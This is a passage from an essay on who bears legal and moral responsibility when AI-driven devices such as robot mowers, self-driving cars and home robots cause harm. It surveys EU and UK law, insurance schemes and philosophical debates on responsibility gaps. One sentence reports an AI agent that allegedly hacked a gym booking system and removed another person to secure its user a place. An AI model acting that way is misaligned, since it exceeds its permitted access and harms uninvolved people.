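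If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the parents need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. Hilbert recommends a similar shift in the burden of proof, also because the company holds the information.

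The rules on updates fit the mower closely. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software under its control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so the company could not use the defence for the June update that invalidated the owner's test with the doll, or regain it by stopping updates it could still send.

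When deciding whether a product is defective under the Directive, a court must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. Suppose the owner presses "continue" every time the mower stops for a dandelion, and the mower gradually learns to be less cautious about everything. The company designed a product that could learn this from ordinary use.

The company still has one important defence, which is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale or while the product was under its control. It cannot rely on its own failure to look. The mower company would have trouble using this defence, because consumer testers had already published results in which mowers rode over dummy limbs. Member states may keep existing rules that deny the defence, and may introduce new ones for specific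 kinds of product if the public interest justifies them. If the defence succeeds, the victim bears the loss unless compensation is available from another source.

The company also cannot legally use its terms of use to limit its liability to the child, or pay the child less because a third party, such as the owner with her broken hedge, contributed to the accident. A court may reduce the payment if the victim was at fault, so an owner who put her own hand under a running mower might receive less than the neighbours' child.

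But the Directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data. It does not, by itself, compensate people who have only lost money. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) mentions an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The person who lost the place would have no claim under these rules, and neither would someone whose phone assistant bought the wrong flight. The moral argument that manufacturers are responsible because they control the design also applies to these losses, but victims would have to rely on other laws.

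### Britain's unfinished reforms

Britain's equivalent law dates from 1987. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, considers it no longer fit for purpose, partly because of AI (*Product Liability Terms of Reference*, 2025). On 8 October 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on replacing much of the law. Its provisional proposals, listed in *Product liability*, include counting software and AI systems as products even when a customer downloads them. Where proof is exceptionally difficult, courts could presume a defect unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. Existing defences would stay, with changes to make them work for digital products.

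The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, so none of this is law. Northern Ireland, however, will adopt the new European rules by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. For some time, a family in Belfast may therefore find it easier than a family in Birmingham to claim for a faulty mower.

For cars, Parliament has already assigned responsibility for the driving itself, rather than for selling a defective product. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, accepts responsibility for how it drives. The car must be at least as safe as one driven by a careful and competent human. If it falls short, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation.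 The company and its senior managers can also commit a crime by giving false safety information or withholding safety information.

The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is in a position to take the controls but isn't driving. While the feature is on, she is not guilty of offences that result from the way the car drives, such as speeding. She must still be fit and qualified to drive, keep the car insured and roadworthy, and make sure children on board wear seat belts. She must also take over when the car properly asks her to. If she doesn't do so within the time allowed, she becomes responsible as the driver again.

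This division of responsibility is morally attractive because the company is responsible for what it controls, and the user keeps duties she can perform. The handover is difficult because whether it is fair to make her the driver again depends on whether she had enough time and warning, and the company's design determines both.

The Act also makes it an offence for a business to use protected terms to promote a car without authorisation, or to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse buyers about whether it can safely drive without their attention. These restrictions are sensible because a company that calls a feature self-driving encourages people to stop watching the road, and it shouldn't then be able to rely on a small-print instruction to keep watching.

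Most of this system still depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Until a car is authorised, its driver remains an ordinary driver, without the immunity of a user-in-charge. Under an earlier Act, the insurer is the first to compensate people hurt by self-driving cars.

### Companies that accept the cost

Some manufacturers have volunteered to take responsibility. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from accidents that happened while its cars in China were using automatic parking. Owners could go to the company's after-sales service instead of claiming on their own insurance.

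The promise shows that a manufacturer can accept this cost and still want to sell the feature, but not that manufacturers could do the same for everything. Parking happens at walking pace, and most accidents cause only minor damage, such as a dented door. BYD knows its system's record and can price the promise as an insurer would. It also agreed to pay without agreeing that it would be to blame, which is consistent.

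### Robots steered by company staff

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, with first deliveries planned for 2026. For chores NEO had not yet learned, the company offered sessions in which a staff member would guide the robot remotely. The human in the loop for those chores therefore worked for 1X, and the owner might not be home.

If the employee moves the robot's arm and knocks a pan of hot water over a child, a person chose the action, so it isn't a device decision. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, explains that an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and instructed them carefully. He contrasts a nightclub bouncer who handles a customer too roughly with one who leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. The club is liable only for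 the first. By the same reasoning, 1X would be liable for a careless operator, but might not be liable under this rule for one who used the robot to spy on an old enemy. Even then, a company that lets its staff see and handle things in strangers' bedrooms has a duty to check what they do there.

Now suppose the employee has just handed control back to the software, which knocks over the same pan. AI systems are not employees and have no legal duties, so Weil's rule no longer applies, and the family must show carelessness or a defect. From the child's point of view, it is odd that the claim depends on who had control in that second. The company designed the robot, employs the operator and decides when to switch between them. It also keeps the record of who was in control, which the family will need.

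The owner still has responsibilities. If she books a cooking session and leaves a toddler in the kitchen, she has been careless in much the same way as the mower's owner who ignored the hedge. But if the human in the loop takes instructions from somebody else, that human's involvement doesn't make the owner the supervisor.

### Unpredictable learning

Manufacturers object that nobody can predict what a learning system will do. In *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, McCabe reports AI companies' warning that unpredictable models make responsibility harder to assign. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what such machines do.

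The objection is weaker for types of accident, such as the 40 expected injuries, than for single events. An editorial in DT Next's *Product liability* adds that if companies cannot trust their programs to stay within the law, they should not release them. That rule is too strict to apply to every product, since a robot vacuum cleaner that occasionally scratches a table leg may still be worth having, but it is much more convincing for products with exposed blades. A manufacturer that can't say how its product will behave near children has good reason to limit where it is sold.

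Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a white paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay make a legal version of this reply. They separate the question of whether a machine is a person from the question of who the law should attribute its actions to. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and could attribute a machine's conduct to the people or companies behind it. This shows that courts can find someone to hold liable, but attributing conduct to a person or company doesn't settle whether they deserve blame.

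California has adopted a modest rule of this kind. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil case by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains, the law does not create strict liability, so the mower company could still argue that the injury was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. The word "used" seems to cover the owner too, so neither the company nor the owner could blame the mower alone.

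### Misuse by the buyer

Manufacturers also have some grounds to complain that buyers do foolish things. If an owner tapes over her mower's camera because the mower keeps stopping, she bears most of the blame for the next accident. Hilbert reaches a similar result by asking whether the user's instructions dominated the outcome and whether the user bypassed reasonable safeguards.

Much misuse is predictable, however, and the manufacturer has to design for it. People will leave a mower running when the phone rings and pick the setting called *quick*. A Florida jury applied similar reasoning in 2025 when it held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had been reaching for his phone. The mower company could prevent the mower from starting when something covers the camera, which would cost little and remove the temptation to cover it. If an owner deliberately bypasses that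 check as well, she becomes responsible.

### The fear of discouraging safer products

The most serious objection is that holding the manufacturer responsible may discourage people from buying a dangerous product that is safer than what it replaces. Suppose that ordinary mowers would injure 100 people a summer in the gardens where the 200,000 robots injure 40. The robot company has prevented 60 injuries, but it pays for the other 40 and receives nothing for the 60. If it adds €8 to the price, a few buyers may keep their old mowers, and some people will be injured as a result.

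For mowers the effect is probably small, because €8 is little compared with the price of the machine. It could be large for a device whose rare failures kill people, or for a small company that one lawsuit could ruin. But removing liability would give the company less reason to reduce the 40 injuries to 20. A better correction would be to hold the makers and users of ordinary mowers to a comparable standard, so that the more dangerous machine doesn't look cheaper merely because its victims pay for their injuries. The objection also has only limited support from history. The editorial in DT Next mentions that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation, and people continued to build aeroplanes.

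Liability can also discourage a company from looking for faults if knowing about them would weaken its position in court. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing about the most advanced AI models rather than household devices, argues that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse. He says society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks, and he wants public bodies or neutral experts to check their work beforehand. The European test for undiscoverable defects partly addresses this problem because it ignores what the particular company knew. Testing products before sale addresses more of it and can prevent injuries, such as a mower striking a child, before there is any need for a lawsuit.

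### Blame and the duty to pay

Most of these arguments support making the manufacturer pay, and fewer support blaming it. Three hypothetical companies illustrate the difference. The first finds in testing that its mower runs over crawling dummies and sells it anyway. The second tests carefully with dummies in every position but misses a rare combination of low sun and a green sleeve. The third does no tests, and its mower happens to stop for every child in its path.

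The first company deserves blame and should pay. The second should pay for a defect that better testing somewhere could have revealed, but it may not deserve blame. The third has nothing to pay for, but it still put other people's children at risk, just as a driver who closes his eyes on the motorway endangers others even if he gets home safely.

Negligence is closer to blame than strict liability is, because it depends on whether someone took reasonable care. But courts often ask rather narrow questions about care. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, a court will ask after a crash whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the benefits of driving a heavy SUV justified the extra danger to others. Similarly, a court might ask whether the mower company followed standard testing practice, but not whether it should have sold a camera-guided mower with exposed blades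 to families. Strict liability makes the company bear the cost of that choice without anyone having to prove it was wrong.

Payment cannot fully replace blame, however. A company that knows about the crawling dummies might decide that €8 per mower is an acceptable expense and continue as before. The parents would have their €40,000 but could still rightly say that the company should never have sold the mower in that state. On Kiener's view of answerability, even the careful second company owes the parents an account of what happened, which a payment made on condition that they keep quiet would not provide.

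People inside the first company may also bear very different amounts of blame. If a tester reported the problem and a manager overruled her to meet the spring sales date, the manager is to blame, not the tester. The company can be to blame as well if it rewarded managers for meeting the date and gave testers no way to stop a sale.

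## Whether some device decisions leave nobody responsible

Suppose that nobody was careless. The mower company tested carefully and missed only the combination of low sun and a green sleeve, and a storm tore the gap in the owner's hedge overnight. Early the next morning the neighbours' child, in a green jumper, crawls through the gap, and the mower cuts the child's hand. The company can still pay the hospital bill, and both the company and the owner can explain what they did beforehand, but perhaps nobody is to blame for the injury.

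### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave such cases their name. He began with ordinary machines, which users can control because the manual describes what the machine will do. That control makes the users responsible. People know how a candle behaves without a written manual, so someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

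No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own rules as it works. Matthias's argument about such machines goes roughly as follows. Premise 4 is added here because he assumes it without stating it.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The users of learning machines lack enough control over some of what those machines do.
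3. The manufacturers and programmers lack it too.
4. The machines themselves cannot be responsible.
5. So learning machines cause some harms for which nobody is responsible.
6. Such harms threaten the consistency of a society's morality and the basis of its liability law.
7. So a society must either give up learning machines or face harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias thinks that giving up the machines is unrealistic, so he wants moral practice and the law to deal with the gap.

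Matthias spends most of his paper defending premise 3. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, so its makers can only test it from outside. If the machine also learns by trial and error while in use, it has to make mistakes to improve, and it may make them where no programmer can see. To support premise 2, Matthias points out that users cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them.

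One of Matthias's examples is similar to the mower case. Sony sold a robot dog, AIBO, that could learn new movements. Matthias imagines an advanced version that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and injures a small child while galloping around the apartment. He asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched the dog on, or nobody is responsible.

The dog suits his argument better than the mower in the green-sleeve case, which had finished learning before it was sold, so the company could test the same software that it sold. The mower that grows less cautious because its owner keeps pressing "continue" is more like the dog. But its maker could have let it learn about dandelions while keeping the rule fixed for anything that might be a limb, and Sony could have limited the dog's speed indoors. Premise 3 is true only where no such limit was available, or where a careful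 maker would not have thought of it.

Error statistics help settle who is responsible for some device decisions, but they still leave some for which nobody is responsible. Matthias knows that manufacturers can predict error rates, but he says that this doesn't help to settle responsibility because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. However, a man who fires a rifle into a wood where people walk is to blame because of the odds, even though he doesn't know whether he will hit anyone. The company that could expect 40 injuries a summer also knew its odds. But odds justify blame only if the risk was unreasonable, and the careful company had reduced its risk as far as anyone could ask.

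Matthias also concedes that some accidents without learning machines leave nobody responsible. In his example, a technician steers a Mars rover by radio from Earth, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common in areas where people can't manage without the machines, such as planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. He doesn't list lawn mowing, and a society that found robot mowers morally intolerable could give them up fairly easily.

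Robert Sparrow made a parallel argument about weapons in 2007. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* quotes his case of an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow sees serious difficulties in prosecuting the programmer, the officer or the machine for the war crime. He holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such killings, so he opposes the weapons, which is the option Matthias called unrealistic.

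### The wish to punish

The parents might receive no compensation, and there might be nobody who deserves punishment. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that the law can provide compensation through strict liability or insurance funds, but has no similar remedy when nobody deserves punishment. People who are harmed look for a culpable wrongdoer. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm, but a robot cannot deserve punishment, and often its makers won't either. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap.

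Danaher's gap is wider than the one in the green-sleeve case. He holds that people deserve this kind of punishment only if they intended the harm, were reckless or were grossly negligent. If the mower company had made an ordinary mistake in its testing, the parents could blame and sue it, but by his standard they could not demand that anyone suffer for the mistake.

He cites two kinds of experiments as evidence for the wish. In some, people paid to punish those who broke a group's rules. In others, they based the punishment on what the offender deserved rather than on what would deter. He does not conclude that robots are bad, but The Gradient reports that one of his worries is scapegoating, in which people who can't find a deserving target punish somebody else. The mower's owner would be an obvious scapegoat because she lives next door and the engineers are strangers.

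*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies by challenging the intuitions behind the wish to punish. If that wish comes from a source unrelated to what people deserve, it is no evidence that somebody ought to suffer. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the parents' anger proves that there must be a culprit. It is a weaker answer to Danaher's worry about scapegoats, because angry people may still blame the owner even after learning where their anger comes from.

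### Four different gaps

Matthias wrote about a single responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, and not all of them arise in the mower case.

A *culpability gap* is a harm for which everyone involved has a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a crash involving an automated car. The driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and several public agencies may all have contributed, though none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that large organisations had this problem before learning software existed, but that opaque software makes it worse. If the green-sleeve accident seems to call for blame at all, it contains a culpability gap. Most of the earlier versions of the story don't,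 because somebody skipped a test or ignored the child on her phone screen.

A *moral accountability gap* arises when people become less able to explain their own and each other's conduct. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. The mower's owner similarly can't explain what happened to the sleeve, and if the engineers can't either, the gap is real. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies also keep their designs secret from competitors. If the mower company knows that low sun confuses the camera but won't admit it, an explanation does exist.

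The *public accountability gap* arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote its software and won't disclose how it works. This would happen if the town council used the mower in a park and could tell the parents only that the software was confidential. The same mower in a private garden doesn't raise this problem, because no public body is using it.

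The fourth, the *active responsibility gap*, can exist before anyone gets hurt. People who design or use a device may not see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or they may see it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. An engineer fails to see her duty if she thinks that her job is to produce an even lawn and that child safety is the legal department's job. The tester who found that the mower ran over crawling dummies recognized her duty but had no way to stop the sale.

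Nothing in the green-sleeve story suggests such a failure, though it could easily occur in a real company. It also differs from Matthias's problem because someone is still responsible. If the engineer ought to have recognised her duty, she may be blameworthy precisely because she didn't.

### Control before and after the accident

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts writers on responsibility gaps into those who doubt the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who consider them a serious worry. Writers in the same group can still reject different premises.

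Sven Nyholm rejects premises 2 and 3, that users and manufacturers lack enough control. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he accepts that a self-driving car can act in a limited sense, but thinks it does so under human authority, as the junior partner in a collaboration. Responsibility then belongs to the people who set its goals, supervise it and can stop or change it, even if they don't select each movement.

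On *alone*, the mower's owner neither supervises it nor can change its software. The company receives the accident reports and sends the updates, so on Nyholm's view the company is mainly responsible. This seems right if the green-sleeve accident is the third of its kind. If it is the first, the company could change the software afterwards but had no reason to change it before. Nyholm could correctly answer that the company also controlled the design and testing, but in this case, by stipulation, it did both well.

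### Responsibility without control

One can also avoid the conclusion by denying premise 1, that responsibility always requires control. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that there is no gap, so he opposes both the pessimists who want to halt such technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, including asking for reasons, imposing sanctions and correcting behaviour. After an accident, people can still do many of these things, and they can direct some of them, such as correction, at the machine itself. His account therefore also weakens premise 4, that machines cannot be responsible.

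Tigard is right that the parents can do more than look for someone to blame. They can question the company, demand a correction and insist that the mower stay off the lawn until it works. But a defender of the culpability gap could accept this and still say that nobody deserves blame. Tigard's reply does succeed against the claim, as Matthias tends to put it, that every kind of responsibility has disappeared.

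Kiener also rejects premise 1, but only for answerability. He argues that a blameless lorry driver owes the family an explanation, drawing on a point from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, a person who had a duty to guard against a kind of harm, and causes it through bad luck, still has a reason to do the next best thing for the victims. Kiener thinks this includes answering to them.

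Kiener extends the argument to people who each contributed only part of the cause. In his example, an engineer's software speeds up a car when it mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather, and the owner has fitted tyres with less grip on wet roads. Together these cause a crash that neither would have caused alone, and neither person was careless. Kiener holds that both are answerable, though one may have a stronger obligation to answer than the other. He therefore speaks of an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

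He admits that an abundance of responsible people creates its own difficulty, because calling on everyone who contributed is impractical and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The company could reduce the problem by collecting its employees' accounts and answering for all of them, as long as it didn't use this to shield someone whose conduct needed examining. The owner would still have to answer for herself.

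Trystan Goetze reaches a similar conclusion in *Mind the Gap* (2022), arguing that computing professionals are morally entangled with the systems they build and so ought to take responsibility for the harm even when they are not to blame. Parents do something like this when they apologise and offer to pay for a neighbour's window that their toddler broke. The comparison works well for a small team that designed the mower from the start, but it is harder to say how entangled an engineer is if she spent three weeks on the charging dock and then changed jobs. Kiener can at least ask whether her work contributed to the injury and whether she had a duty to guard against it.

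Neither reply shows that somebody is to blame for the green-sleeve accident. Kiener also asks why anyone would need blame once there was a fair and workable practice of answering. Blame could follow if the answers revealed carelessness, and otherwise nothing would be missing. Parents who have heard a full and honest account may well feel that something is missing, but that feeling may be grief, and it doesn't show that the company or the owner deserved worse than they got.

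### Whether a gap would be bad

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may sometimes arise but rejects premise 6, that they are a serious threat. Champagne describes his reasoning in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) to argue against it. The most obvious worry is that people will take less care if nobody can blame them. Königs replies that a gap can arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. A company that skips its tests can still be blamed, so it still has a reason to test.

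Champagne has two objections. The first is that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. If holding people responsible is good, he argues, being unable to do so must be bad. But this objection depends on what "gap" means. If a gap is an absence of responsibility where there ought to be some, then it is bad by definition, and Königs can say that the green-sleeve accident isn't one. If a gap is a harm for which someone *seems* to be to blame, although nobody meets the conditions for blame, then the appearance may be mistaken, and we can stay calm about the gap without contradiction.

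His second objection is that a truly autonomous robot's choices have no causal link to its makers' choices, so it makes no sense to ask engineers to foresee and limit the harm. He says it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built such a robot, and that nobody has built one yet. Whether or not this argument holds for robots with something like free will, it matters a great deal who trained a mower and what they trained it to avoid.

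A more practical objection is that Königs's incentive works only if outsiders can tell a careful company from a careless one. A careless company may blame bad luck if its software is opaque and it controls the test records. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if more people have legitimate excuses, people will be less motivated to prevent harm and victims will be less likely to be compensated. They accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and even morally acceptable, but they dispute that anyone yet knows how to identify those gaps.

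Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI failures that are nobody's fault to bridge collapses. People accept that a bridge may collapse without anyone being at fault, if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI failures in the same way if the technology reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and its makers keep failures as rare as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this comes close to assuming what needs proof. Engineers have settled standards for bridges, but people still disagree about what reasonable care requires for learning software. Everyone knows by now that a mower's maker should test on crawling dummies, but it is much less clear how many combinations of light and clothing are enough.

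Danaher has since gone further than Königs. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome, because people sometimes face choices in which every option seriously wrongs someone, and leaving such a choice to a machine could spare them the burden of having made it. This argument has some appeal for a car that must hit one of two people, but none for the mower, which could have stopped and left only a little grass uncut.

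### Blaming the device

So far only Tigard has questioned premise 4, that the machine cannot be responsible. Some people argue that there is a gap because the machine is responsible. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* describes an argument that a machine which initiates actions, adapts and learns is responsible for what it does, so nobody else is. Since nobody can hold a machine to account, the result resembles an accident caused by someone who has since died. But it doesn't follow that nobody else is responsible, because blaming the mower need not reduce the blame on the company or the owner.

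An airline came close to making this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including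 interest and fees.

Gervais and Nay propose attributing an AI's conduct to the people or companies behind it without making the AI a legal person, which would turn this kind of answer into a general approach. But the mower has at least two obvious parties behind it, where the chatbot had only one, so a court would still need a reason to attribute the drive across the lawn to the company, the owner or both. The tribunal also found that the airline had been careless, so its decision doesn't show who would be to blame if everyone had taken care.

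The best case for holding machines themselves responsible is that blame could correct their behaviour. When others criticise someone for a wrong, guilt often leads that person to act differently next time. An essay in The Gradient argues that future robots will need something similar to work well among people. It describes "machine guilt" as an internal state that represents an action as wrong, registers how serious it was, and causes the robot to revise how it judges such actions. This state need not involve pain. The essay is about military robots and admits that suitable ones are a long way off. But if the purpose of blame is to correct behaviour, a robot that corrects itself when people blame it seems to be a proper target.

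People already hold some robots accountable for their decisions. In an experiment the essay describes, a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly insisted that the players had failed to win. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the players held it at least partly accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. The researchers were secretly controlling Robovie, but most players thought it was running by itself. The experiment therefore shows how readily people hold a machine accountable, even when a person is making its decisions.

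Suppose that the mower had machine guilt. The parents tell it what it did, it raises the penalty for misclassifying sleeves, and every other mower receives the change overnight. That would be valuable, but an engineer could have achieved the same thing with an ordinary update. The mower still could not answer to the parents, because it had no reasons of its own for driving on that it could now defend or regret. It also has no money to pay for the treatment, and giving up its time would be no sacrifice. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that people should take an "objective attitude" towards AI systems, managing them instead of resenting them. That attitude is right for today's mowers, at least.

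A future machine that understood reasons, kept promises and had something to lose might change this. Until then, a company could easily program its mower to apologise and sound sorry. If that comforted the parents so much that they stopped asking the company for its test records, the apology would have harmed them.

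## The case for holding society responsible

After the green-sleeve accident, the parents may find that nobody owes them any money. The owner took care, and the European Directive's defence for undiscoverable defects may protect the mower company. The family then pays for the treatment unless the money comes from another source, such as the rest of society.

"Society is responsible" can mean that society should pay for the harm, that it shares the blame because it allowed such mowers into gardens, or that it has a duty to decide how much risk from them is acceptable. Each claim can be true without the others. A country may pay for earthquake damage without being to blame for the earthquake. A parliament that carelessly licensed a dangerous machine would be to blame even if the manufacturer paid for all the harm.

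### Why users might share the cost

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) assume that self-driving cars will have fewer and less severe accidents than the average driver, and ask who should be responsible for the accidents that remain. They argue for shared payment, collected from the people who use the cars rather than from all taxpayers.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would not make the manufacturer pay for everything, because the cost might stop companies from developing self-driving cars at all. Even a 5 per cent reduction in accidents would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States, so the state has a strong moral reason to limit manufacturers' liability. It should not remove that liability altogether, since manufacturers would then have less reason to improve their cars. A company that knowingly sells a car with a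 major safety defect, as Ford did with the Pinto, should still be liable. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin leave others to decide where the limit should be. They predict that full liability would be ruinous, but BYD's promise to pay for parking accidents suggests that this is false for at least some functions.

The philosopher Patrick Lin raised a problem for any argument based on the number of lives saved. If self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 32,000 a year to 16,000, they might save 20,000 people but kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. The state would then seem to be sacrificing some citizens for the benefit of others, which it may not do. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that the decision should be judged by each person's risk when it is made. A glued-in windscreen occasionally delays a rescue and someone dies, but having one was still in that person's interest. They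 add the condition that no identifiable group may end up at greater risk than before.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin next consider requiring the user to watch the road and intervene. They consider this duty legitimate as long as it makes the roads safer, but it becomes harder to justify as the cars improve. Dangerous situations become harder to foresee, and a nervous user may override a car that was driving well. Emergencies also become very rare. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If a self-driving car has one every 2 million kilometres, someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year will wait 133 years for it, on average. Once users typically cannot prevent such accidents, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin regard blaming them as a form of defamation, because the state would be declaring that a user's inattention had killed someone when attention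 would have made no difference.

Even a user with no duty to supervise her self-driving car has chosen to use a machine that may hurt people, so one could hold her responsible for whatever it does. But a user whose car hits a child did the same as every other user and was merely unlucky. Thomas Nagel holds that luck can matter morally once someone has done something wrong, so a careless driver who kills a child is more to blame than an equally careless one who hits nobody. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, because everyone who drives knowingly puts others at risk. On Nagel's view, every driver unlucky enough to kill someone would then be gravely to blame, which they find absurd. A defender of Nagel could answer that bad luck adds only a little blame when the fault is tiny. That answer would preserve the idea of moral luck, but it would hardly justify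 making one person pay for all the harm.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin conclude that all users should share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend partly on the distance they drive. The users did nothing blameworthy, but they take part in a practice that endangers others.

### Six euros an owner

Suppose a country has 100,000 robot mowers, which injure 20 people a year at an average cost of €30,000. The injuries cost €600,000 a year, or €6 per owner. A bad year with 30 injuries would cost €9 per owner, so a fund would need a reserve, as well as money for administration.

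A €6 payment means that no owner has to pay €30,000 because her mower happened to injure a child. The parents get the treatment paid for, even after the green-sleeve accident, without having to prove that the software was defective or that anyone neglected the hedge.

The family still doesn't know why the mower drove on, or whether the company should have tested it on green sleeves in low sun. The payment also doesn't show that 20 injuries a year are acceptable. If the owner saw the child on her phone and did nothing, her €6 contribution doesn't excuse her. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin are discussing accidents with well-maintained vehicles that nobody has tampered with, so the fund could pay the family and then reclaim the money from an owner who had taped over the camera.

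Charging taxpayers who own no mower is harder to justify, since they get none of the convenience. But if self-driving cars make the roads safer for pedestrians too, it could be fair for everyone to contribute.

### Keeping pressure on manufacturers

A manufacturer that pays for injuries itself saves €3 a mower by halving them, but it saves nothing under a flat levy on owners. This is a serious objection to pooling, although Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin give no data on the size of the effect.

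Premiums that depend on risk can restore part of the incentive. Suppose two companies have each sold 50,000 of the mowers, and one company's mowers injure 15 people a year while the other's injure five. Under a flat levy, every owner pays €6. If owners pay only for injuries caused by their own company's mowers, the first company's customers pay €9 each and the second's pay €3, and the first company has to explain to its customers why its mowers cost three times as much to insure.

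Insurers struggle to set fair premiums for new products because they have too few accidents to learn from. A new mower model with 2,000 units in use would injure 0.4 people a year at the average rate. Even if it were three times as dangerous as average, it would have about a 30 per cent chance of injuring nobody in its first year. To set a fair premium, insurers would also need test results and records of near misses.

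Car insurers want that kind of information. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) asked whether insurers should receive vehicle data to model risk and set prices, as well as to settle claims. Manufacturers generally supported sharing data to establish who was liable, but wanted any disclosure to be proportionate to its purpose. The data might reveal where people have been and how they drive.

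### Britain's insurer-first rule

British law on compulsory motor insurance has long aimed to compensate victims quickly and fairly, according to the official notes to the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. The Act's rules on self-driving cars have been in force since April 2021, and Goudkamp notes that they apply throughout the United Kingdom except Northern Ireland.

1. The government lists the vehicles that can safely and lawfully drive themselves in at least some circumstances.
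2. If a listed and insured vehicle causes an accident on a public road while driving itself, its insurer pays for deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property. The person in the driving seat can claim for her injuries too.
3. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer or another driver.

The vehicle only has to be part of the cause, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Victims who helped cause their own injuries may receive less compensation.

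The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* also treats owners and bystanders differently. If an owner doesn't install an update that she should know is critical to safety, and is hurt as a result, her policy may allow the insurer to refuse to pay her. If the missing update causes the car to hit a pedestrian, the insurer must pay the pedestrian and can reclaim the money from the owner as far as the policy allows. This is fair, because the pedestrian had no say in whether the owner installed the update.

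Letting insurers recover their payments from manufacturers also addresses the worry about incentives. An insurer that has paid for a dozen similar accidents can see a pattern that one family could not, and it can afford to sue. But it can recover only from someone who is liable, so after a green-sleeve accident on the road it would recover nothing, and its customers would bear the cost through their premiums. It might also choose not to pursue a good claim if proving the defect would cost more than it had paid out.

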